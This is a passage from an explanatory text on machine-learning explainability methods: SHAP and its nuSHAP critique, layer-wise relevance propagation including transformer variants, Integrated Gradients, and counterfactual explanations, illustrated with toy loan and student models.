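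The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from non-urban households, and 0 for those not studying arts. The case to explain is an honours science student from an urban household, for whom the tree predicts 1. Her honours status alone guarantees this prediction, and without it the prediction could not be 1, whatever her other two features were.

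There are 12 possible students. If all are equally likely, the average prediction is 17/12. Feature 1 then makes the following contributions.

| Already known | Expected output before | After adding honours | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| Urban | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| Science | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| Urban, science | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

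The contributions add up to zero. Feature 2 changes the expected output only when nothing else is known, from 17/12 to 5/3, and scores 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 0.083. Feature 3 lowers it from 17/12 to 1/2 when nothing is known and from 5/3 to 1/2 when only "urban" is known. Its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\left(-\tfrac{11}{12}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\times\left(-\tfrac{7}{6}\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

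So the one feature that fixes the output gets no credit, and two features that could not have changed it get some.

The exact zero depends on the numbers in the tree. Marques-Silva and Huang also change the two arts predictions from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, which doesn't affect the prediction for any honours student. The scores become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, and honours status moves from last place to first. This happens because the average prediction drops from 17/12 to 11/12, which puts it below the student's prediction instead of above it, though Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason inscrutable. It is still odd that changing the predictions for other students can reorder the reasons for hers.

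Other models have the same problem. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a family of two-feature models in which the deciding feature always scores 0 and the other scores $\alpha$, which the designer can make as large as desired. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model that behaves in the same way, so the problem can occur without jumps between categories.

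To see how common such cases are, the critics checked all the yes/no functions of four yes/no features. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other values are. Over 99% of the functions gave some irrelevant feature a non-zero score for at least one input. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. By Marques-Silva's totals, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most a tenth of all the individual cases.

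*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) found a higher rate in a decision tree that uses signs such as neck stiffness and seizures, taken from earlier medical research. An irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases, or about 20%.

The loan model has a mild version of the problem. Ana's lack of income is enough for a refusal, so her record and home are irrelevant in the critics' sense, yet their Shapley values are +1/12 and −1/24. Income still ranks far ahead of both, as it should.

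### nuSHAP

The critics accept Shapley's formula and blame the value function. Marques-Silva and Huang say the scores mislead because the formula counts contributions to every coalition and because the averages use the numerical values of the classes. One repair addresses the second problem by replacing the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same as the student's and 0 if it changes. Honours status then scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0. But the repair doesn't fix Ana's scores. The loan model's output is already 0 or 1, so the repair only reverses their signs. Marques-Silva acknowledges that problems remain for yes/no classifiers.

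The more thorough repair gives a coalition a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it does not:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Honours status now scores 1 and the other features 0. Ana's income scores 1, and her record and home score 0. Ben needed both his income and his record, so they get 1/2 each. An applicant with all three advantages would get 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the record and the home, which can substitute for each other.

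nuSHAP is a tool that estimates these scores. It samples random orderings of the features, and Létoffé and colleagues set it to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with a probability of at least 98.5%. Checking a guarantee over every possible input is too slow for a complex model, so nuSHAP can check it over a sample of inputs. This weakens the guarantee. If nobody else in the sample has exactly Ana's income in pounds, no record can contradict the claim that her income settles the matter, and income passes the test by default. Grouping incomes into ranges, or using a sample that reuses her values, would reduce the problem.

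Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 cases from each table of data and 20 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap between the two methods' top five features from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. Five of the datasets show the range of scores. The SHAP rankings here ignore sign, which makes the comparison fairer because nuSHAP's scores are never negative.

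| Dataset and model | Average overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 0.84 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Spambase, nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Coil2000, boosted trees | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The paper's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is too strong for the datasets at the top of the table. Part of the pattern may also come from the number of features. Iris has only four, so any two rankings will overlap a good deal, whereas a ranking for a digit image includes only five of its 784 pixels. The run times may not be a fair comparison either, because nuSHAP reused samples that SHAP had already collected.

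An earlier paper on nuSHAP, *The Explanation Game* (2025), treats low overlap with nuSHAP as evidence that SHAP's rankings mislead in almost all of the tests. But the overlap measures only how far the two tools agree, so it can't show which one is wrong. Marques-Silva says nuSHAP is still a prototype.

Marques-Silva and Huang also criticize the SHAP software, citing experiments in which its rankings were almost unrelated to exact SHAP scores for classifiers with many features. This would matter even to someone who rejects their other arguments. Some of the gap might come from the choice of reference, since exact scores that treat all inputs as equally likely will differ from scores based on real records.

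### Average contribution or guaranteed result

A defender of SHAP can reply that an average contribution and a logical guarantee are different things, so a mismatch between them is not an error. Marques-Silva notes that Shapley values are defined by axioms and have no immediate relationship with sufficient reasons. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, slides on the website of the US insurance commissioners' association, Sheh similarly advises matching the technique to the application's requirements.

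The critics point out that SHAP's supporters promised more than an average. Marques-Silva quotes Strumbelj and Kononenko, whose 2010 paper introduced an early form of the method. They wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero, and that the scores would reflect any effect the features might have on the output.

Much of the dispute is about what "no influence" means. Shapley's nullity axiom applies to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. A student's field of study doesn't qualify, because it changes the prediction for students without honours. The critics mean a feature that makes no difference once the facts that decide this student's prediction are fixed. Both readings are reasonable, but SHAP is proven to assign zero only to features that have no influence in Shapley's sense.

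The reply therefore works as a defence of the mathematics. SHAP explains why the science student's prediction is 1 when the average is 17/12, and a large part of the explanation is that the student is not in the arts, where predictions run as high as 7. The critics' charge that the scores "mislead" also depends partly on definition. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless they are zero for all the irrelevant features and only those, a condition nuSHAP is designed to meet.

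The reply is a weaker defence of how people use SHAP. Few readers of a chart headed "feature importance" will realise that it explains how far a prediction is from an average. If a lender ranked the reasons for Ana's refusal by their negative SHAP scores, her lack of a home would come second, and she might reasonably conclude that a home would have helped. She would not conclude that from nuSHAP's scores of 1, 0 and 0.

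nuSHAP's all-or-nothing standard has costs of its own. Suppose a clean record raises an applicant's chance of approval from 10% to 99%, and the last 1% depends on some very unusual combination of other features. The record on its own guarantees nothing, so nuSHAP values it no more than an empty coalition, and gives it credit only for completing larger sets. The scores also always add up to 1 and have no minus signs. They cannot tell Ana that her clean record counted in her favour, or help a bank to work out why its model scores one group of customers 20 points below the average.

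## Tracing a prediction back through a neural network

Hiding each pixel of a 224 by 224 image in turn would mean running the network 50,176 times. Someone with access to the network's internals can score every pixel in an image, or every word in a text, with one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass uses the weights and intermediate values that produced the prediction, so it follows the actual computation, whereas LIME has to infer it from outputs. Some of these methods also use only the real input, so they don't depend on the model's outputs for people who could not exist.

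### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up along with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The usual choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero. For unit $j$,

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method known as LRP. It treats the output $f(x)$ as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back from each unit to the units that fed it, until it reaches the input. The total should stay the same at every layer:

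$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

This is the conservation principle. It resembles Shapley's efficiency rule, except that LRP divides the whole output, not its distance from an average.

Conservation does not settle how to divide the relevance. Giving all the credit for Ben's approval to home ownership would also conserve the total. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy. Their basic rule shares out a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its total:

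$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

An input that supplied 30% of a unit's total gets 30% of that unit's relevance. This produces extreme values when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a unit receives 5 and −4.99, its total is 0.01, and the two inputs get 500 and −499 times the unit's relevance.

The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator to prevent this. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the multiples in the example fall to about 45 and −45. But they add up to only 0.09, so $\varepsilon$ absorbs 91% of the relevance.

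A third rule counts only positive contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_h (x_h w_{hj})^+ + b_j^+}\, R_j,$$

where $^+$ replaces negative values with zero. Nothing can blow up, but evidence against the prediction disappears. Bach and colleagues have a more general version that handles positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user set the balance between them.

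### Ben's approval and Ana's refusal

Three rectifier units are enough to write the loan model as a network:

$$f = \max(0,\, I+R-1) + \max(0,\, I+H-1) - \max(0,\, I+R+H-2).$$

$I$ is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, $R$ is 1 if they have a clean record, and $H$ is 1 if they have a home. Each is 0 otherwise. The first unit switches on when the applicant has an income and a clean record, and the second when they have an income and a home. The third switches on when they have all three, which lowers their score from 2 to 1.

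Ben has an income and a clean record, so only the first unit is active. Its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The basic rule gives 1 to his income, 1 to his record and −1 to the bias. Those three numbers add up to his score of 1, but the values in a chart that showed only the features would add up to 2. The positive-only rule ignores the negative bias and gives 1/2 each to his income and his record. Both rules give 0 to his lack of a home.

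For Ana, every unit is off and the output is 0, so LRP has nothing to distribute and all her scores are zero. They don't explain why the lender refused her. Explaining a separate "refuse" output might not help either, because the basic rule multiplies each weight by the input's value, and Ana's income is coded as 0. If the network had scored refusals and had an input for "lacks an income", that input could get the full score of 1. Which inputs LRP can credit therefore depends on how the developers coded the facts.

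### Why different layers get different rules

In a deep network, the basic rule tends to produce speckled, noisy maps, because small irregularities build up as the calculation passes back through many layers. Positive-only rules give cleaner maps, but they lose the evidence against a class. Practitioners often mix the two. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule, with $\varepsilon = 1$, for the last layer of its tissue classifiers and a rule that separates positive from negative contributions for the convolutional layers below. (Convolutional layers scan an image for small patterns.)

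The gamma rule offers a compromise. It replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma w^+$, which boosts positive weights. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. If the bias counts towards the total, Ben's income and record each get

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

which falls from 1 at $\gamma = 0$ to 5/6 at $\gamma = 0.25$ and towards 1/2 after that.

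There is no standard value for $\gamma$. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.25 for most layers and 0.05 for the convolutional layers of one model family. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) uses 130 for the convolutional layer of an image model and 0.001 for its other linear layers. A heat map labelled "LRP" is hard to interpret unless its maker reports these settings.

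### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how sensitive the output is to a feature. In a linear model it is the feature's weight, which is the same for every applicant. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives "gradient × input", which differs between applicants.

Both methods fail when a model's output levels off. Suppose a lender's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from £0 to £20,000, then stays flat. For an applicant who earns £50,000, the gradient is zero, so her income appears irrelevant.

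Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed Integrated Gradients to fix this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves in a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the applicant on £50,000 and a reference of zero, the slope is 1/20,000 over the first 40% of the path and zero afterwards. The score for her income is 50,000 × 0.4 / 20,000 = 1, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few dozen or more points on the line, so the method needs that many backward passes instead of one.

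The choice of reference matters as much here as it does for Shapley values. The two methods agree on Ana's scores when the reference is Ben, and also when it is an applicant with none of the three advantages.

Ben's path starts from the applicant with nothing and adds a growing fraction $\alpha$ of an income and of a clean record. The first unit switches on halfway, when $2\alpha - 1$ becomes positive, so each feature gets 1/2. But nobody has half a clean record, and the table of eight decisions does not cover such an applicant. If the first unit were $\max(0,\, 2I+R-2)$, all eight decisions would stay the same, but the unit would switch on two-thirds of the way along, and Ben's income would score 2/3 and his record 1/3. Two lenders that make identical decisions about real applicants could therefore send Ben different explanations, because their networks treat impossible applicants differently.

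Grad-CAM, another gradient method, is popular for images. It takes the grids of features from a late convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds them together and keeps only the positive values. The heat map takes little compute and is usually smooth but coarse. If the grid is seven by seven, each cell covers a 32-by-32 patch of a 224-by-224 image.

### When these methods give the same answer

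| Ben's scores | Income | Record | Home | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from an applicant with nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, same reference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows match because an active rectifier's output equals its total, which makes the factor $R_j / z_j$ in the basic rule equal to the gradient with respect to that unit. Passing this gradient back through the weights and multiplying by the input gives gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence, with the epsilon rule, for rectifier networks without biases. The two sets of scores still agree in Ben's network, which has biases, but they no longer add up to the output.

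If the network had no biases, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero would agree too. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. For a purely linear model and a reference of zero, every method in the table except the positive-only rule gives each input a score equal to its weight times its value.

Ben's two sets of scores also mean different things. Each 1 is the amount his score would fall if he lost that feature alone, and losing either one would remove his whole score. The halves divide a single approval between two features that were both necessary.

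### The horse classifier

The best-known discovery made with LRP appears in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard benchmark. The heat maps for many horse photos highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier report a horse. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

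This flaw was accidental, unlike the snow in LIME's husky test, and the edited photos confirmed it independently of the heat maps. The classifier was an older type of model based on counts of visual patterns rather than a neural network, but LRP also covers such models. Bach and colleagues had already seen signs of something similar in their 2015 paper, where blue sky seemed to help a classifier of this general type to recognise aeroplanes.

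### Randomising the weights

A striking heat map may depend more on the picture than on the model. To check for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back, kept producing much the same map. Adebayo and colleagues noted that some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

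*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) extended the criticism to several LRP rules and explained the failure mathematically. Passing relevance back with a positive-only rule amounts to multiplying by a series of matrices with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually gives nearly the same distribution of relevance wherever it started. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the left is split 5/9 to 4/9 after two layers and 50.2% to 49.8% after five. Relevance that starts on the right ends up split almost the same way, so the heat map for "cat" looks like the heat map for "dog".

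Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Units with large values in those lower layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. They also found that noisy maps score better on the similarity measures used in these tests, because noise makes maps less similar to each other.

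The reply makes a failed randomisation test weaker evidence against a method, but it does not refute the mathematics of Sixt and colleagues, which applies to any similarity measure. The basic rule avoids that problem because it allows negative contributions. Using it in the upper layers delays the loss of class information, though a long run of positive-only layers below could still make explanations for different classes hard to tell apart.

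### Extending LRP to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that the 2015 rules did not cover. The main one is attention, in which each word draws information from other words. The network calculates attention weights $A$ and uses them to mix lists of numbers called values, $V$:

$$O = AV, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

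$Q$ and $K$ also come from the input, $d_k$ is their width, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The basic rule assumes fixed weights, but here the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text.

Gradients do badly on transformers. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) attribute this mainly to attention and to layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. If scaling all of a layer's inputs by the same positive factor leaves its output unchanged, the gradient × input scores sum to zero, $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i = 0$, however strong the prediction. Their method, CP-LRP, treats the normaliser and the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It therefore cannot explain why the network attended to one word rather than another.

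Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, included the attention weights. Half the relevance of each product goes to $A$ and half to $V$, which is the Shapley split for a product when the reference is zero. For softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line at the actual input, which gives

$$R_i = x_i\Bigl(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is an input to softmax, $s_i$ is the matching output and $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above. Layer normalisation passes relevance through unchanged. In practice, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner (2026)* describes, a program can compute gradient × input with a few changes to the backward pass.

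To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order, and compared the effects on the output. Higher scores indicate greater faithfulness.

| Method | Image transformer | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
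| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | | |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP came from the gamma rule, not the new treatment of attention. That treatment made more difference on text, where Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise and kept the epsilon rule. AttnLRP also needs only about one forward and one backward pass, plus an extra forward pass if saving memory, while a perturbation method that hides one word at a time needs 1,000 forward passes for a 1,000-word text.

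The backward pass also scores the units inside the network. When a small language model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP picked out a unit that responded to text about cold. Switching that unit off and amplifying a unit linked to sweets made the model place ice bears in a candy store.

### Disputes over the attention rules

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies. For example, if a program computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, splitting the score equally at each multiplication gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. A single three-way split would give them 8 each. The scores from two simplified attention networks that computed the same function in different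 orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

You and colleagues also compared both methods with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to single words. On short film reviews, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. The gap on short reviews is weaker evidence against AttnLRP than it looks, because leave-one-out, like any one-at-a-time test, misses the importance of words that can stand in for each other. When You and colleagues removed many words in sequence from the short reviews, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant words slightly better than both CP-LRP and leave-one-out.

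CP-LRP, which sends all relevance through the values, conserves more of it than AttnLRP's softmax rule. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance and the softmax rule kept 0.29. But the softmax rule located objects better on a standard image transformer, so a user may have to choose between a map that locates objects better and one that conserves more relevance. Early transformer versions of LRP left out the blocks between attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models (2025)*. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions also ignored the signals that encode word order, which breaks conservation.

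### Rules for any network

Every new network design used to need its own LRP code. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias released in December 2025, attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of whole layers. Its main technical problem is missing input values. For example, dividing relevance between $a$ and $b$ in $a + b$ requires both numbers, but training software doesn't store them because the gradient of the sum with respect to each is 1 whatever their values. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then fills in the result.

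Its rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for images, text and sound. On an image transformer, it matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46 and ran faster (9.7 iterations per second against 6.0), but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB). Gradient × input ran at 60 iterations per second, but its faithfulness score was about zero, no better than random. The tests covered models of up to about a billion parameters, far smaller than leading language models.

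HiLRP, which Nishankar and colleagues published in September 2026, targets newer image transformers that divide pictures into windows or merge patches, and uses just four types of operation. They compared it with 14 other methods on ten architectures, and every older method failed on at least one family. Grad-CAM did worse than a random point on EfficientViT, which lacks the final grid of features that Grad-CAM needs. On the same model, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 97% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a fixed blob in the middle of the frame also does very well on datasets of large, centred objects.

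When they applied AttnLRP to these newer designs without the missing rules, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the output. The heat maps still highlighted the right objects, so people would not notice the failure from them. A developer can catch it by adding up the relevance at each layer and comparing the total with the output, which takes almost no extra computing.

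*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild (2026)* used AttnLRP to investigate language models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. It explained the difference between the scores of two possible next words, which is often more informative than explaining one score alone. In one case, the prompt banned commas, and the two candidates were a comma and the word "and". AttnLRP and CP-LRP both gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", though AttnLRP was more sharply focused. Plain gradients spread importance more widely across the prompt.

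## Saying what would have changed the decision

Attributions rank Ana's lack of an income as the main reason for her refusal, but she can't tell from the ranking whether an income alone would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation shows that the model would have approved her if she'd had a steady income and her other answers had been the same.

People often explain an event by saying what would have changed it. According to *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), a natural answer to a "why" question compares what happened with an imagined case in which one key cause was different. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her normally wants to know why it didn't approve her.

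*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that people can understand an automated decision, contest it or get a better one next time without understanding the model, if they are told what would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. The lender reveals one fact about its model and keeps the rest secret. That fact is exact, and anyone able to query the model can check it by entering the higher income, whereas LIME's coefficients describe only an approximation of the model. Describing the model's internal workings to a customer would be far less practical, since even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades has 941 weights.

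### Searching for the smallest change

Training a model adjusts its weights and leaves the data alone. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

In this formula, $x$ is the applicant, $x'$ is the altered version of her, $y'$ is the output she wants, and $d$ is a distance. The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and $d$ penalises straying from the real applicant. The number $\lambda$ balances the two. In practice, a program raises $\lambda$ in steps until the output is close enough to $y'$.

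Suppose an applicant scores 0.3 and needs 0.5. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to her score, and the distance is her raise divided by £10,000. If $\lambda$ is 25 or less, the best solution is no raise. At 50 the best raise is £10,000, at 100 it is £15,000, and at 1,000 it is £19,500. The best raise approaches the £20,000 she needs but never reaches it, so the program has to stop when her score is within some tolerance of 0.5.

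When there are several features, the distance determines which of them change. Wachter and colleagues recommend

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely feature $k$ varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if the feature varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

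They used the law student network to show how much this matters. They asked what would have made the prediction average for a black student whose predicted grade was below average.

| Distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The actual student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared differences, raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
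| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Grades span only a few points, so changing them adds little distance in raw units, and the search returns a grade average well above the usual maximum of about 4. All three answers also change the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depends on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

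### One answer for Ana, two for another applicant

For the loan model, the distance can be the number of answers that change. Ana needs only one change, a steady income, to be approved. The explanation leaves out her clean payment record because the record stays the same. But an income is enough only because her record is clean. The model rejects anyone who has an income but neither a clean record nor a home. If Ana missed some payments while looking for work, she could find a job, reapply and be rejected again. The lender could prevent this misunderstanding by adding "as long as your payment record stays clean".

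An applicant with none of the three features has two equally small answers, income plus record and income plus home, so distance gives no reason to prefer either. A program that returns only one might return income plus home to someone who could never afford a home.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed DiCE to return several different answers. It searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together by minimising

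$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)}.$$

The first term falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the decision threshold, so moving it further doesn't reduce the term. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the applicant's actual data. The determinant of $K$ rewards variety among the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, it is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

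Let the distance between two answers be the share of the three loan features that differ. The answers "income plus record" and "income plus home" differ in two of the three, so their similarity is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$ and the determinant is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The applicant with none of the three features would therefore get both answers.

The reward for variety can also produce silly answers. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues used ($\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$), the best-scoring pair for Ana is "get an income" and "get an income, buy a home and ruin your payment record". That pair scores −0.31, where lower is better. If the second answer is changed to "get an income and buy a home", the pair's score worsens to −0.19 because the two answers are too similar. DiCE lets the user forbid changes to a feature such as the payment record, which would remove the silly answer.

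Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about incomes, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers requested ten at once, while simpler search methods returned more duplicates or failures as they requested more. The tradeoff was that DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs.

### Plausible people and possible changes

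A counterfactual can be close to the applicant and still describe a person who could not exist. With images, the nearest input that gets a different label is often the same picture with changes too small to see. In the income data, DiCE started from a single woman of 22 with a high-school education, and one of its counterfactuals was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues note that changing features independently can also produce a person with a higher degree and a lower age.

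*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 methods, many of which try to prevent this. Some move the applicant towards real people whom the model approves, which works only if the data contain enough of them. Others search among the outputs of a network that has learned to generate realistic records, so the answers are only as good as that network. Constraint solvers can enforce strict rules such as "age cannot fall" and guarantee the smallest permitted change, but they can become very slow on large models. Gradient searches like the one Wachter and colleagues use are fast but can produce an unrealistic combination of values.

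A realistic change may still be impossible for a particular person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) builds each person's limits into the search for counterfactuals. These limits can rule out every counterfactual. For example, the loan model approves nobody without a steady income, so an applicant who cannot get one cannot act on any counterfactual.

Distance is also a poor measure of effort. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a lender that tells two people to earn $700 more a month. That is a 9% raise for the one who earns $8,000 and a 58% raise for the one who earns $1,200, but the two changes are equal under the usual distance measures. An alternative is to count how many percentiles of the population a person has to climb. Under this measure, climbing is still exactly as hard as falling by the same amount, which is rarely true.

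Counterfactuals usually require larger changes when they must be plausible. In a benchmark in *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), a nearest-neighbour method, which relies on similar real records, produced changes 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' search. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that adding distance to a search based on the model's uncertainty markedly improved plausibility and stability, but that somewhat fewer of the counterfactuals changed the decision.

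Counterfactuals also depend on the model itself. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, replaced only the final classifying part of their models. Accuracy hardly changed, but the counterfactuals did, because the new decision boundaries ran through regions where the data was denser or sparser. A lender could therefore choose between equally accurate models by the quality of their counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains a model so that its counterfactuals are plausible and actionable. Outside auditors and most customers of a model supplier cannot use this remedy, because they cannot retrain the model.

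### How much the answer depends on the search

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. Two different counterfactuals are each "minimal" by a standard definition. The nearest one raises the income by €40,000 and the age by ten years, while the one with the fewest changes keeps the income the same and raises the age to 70.

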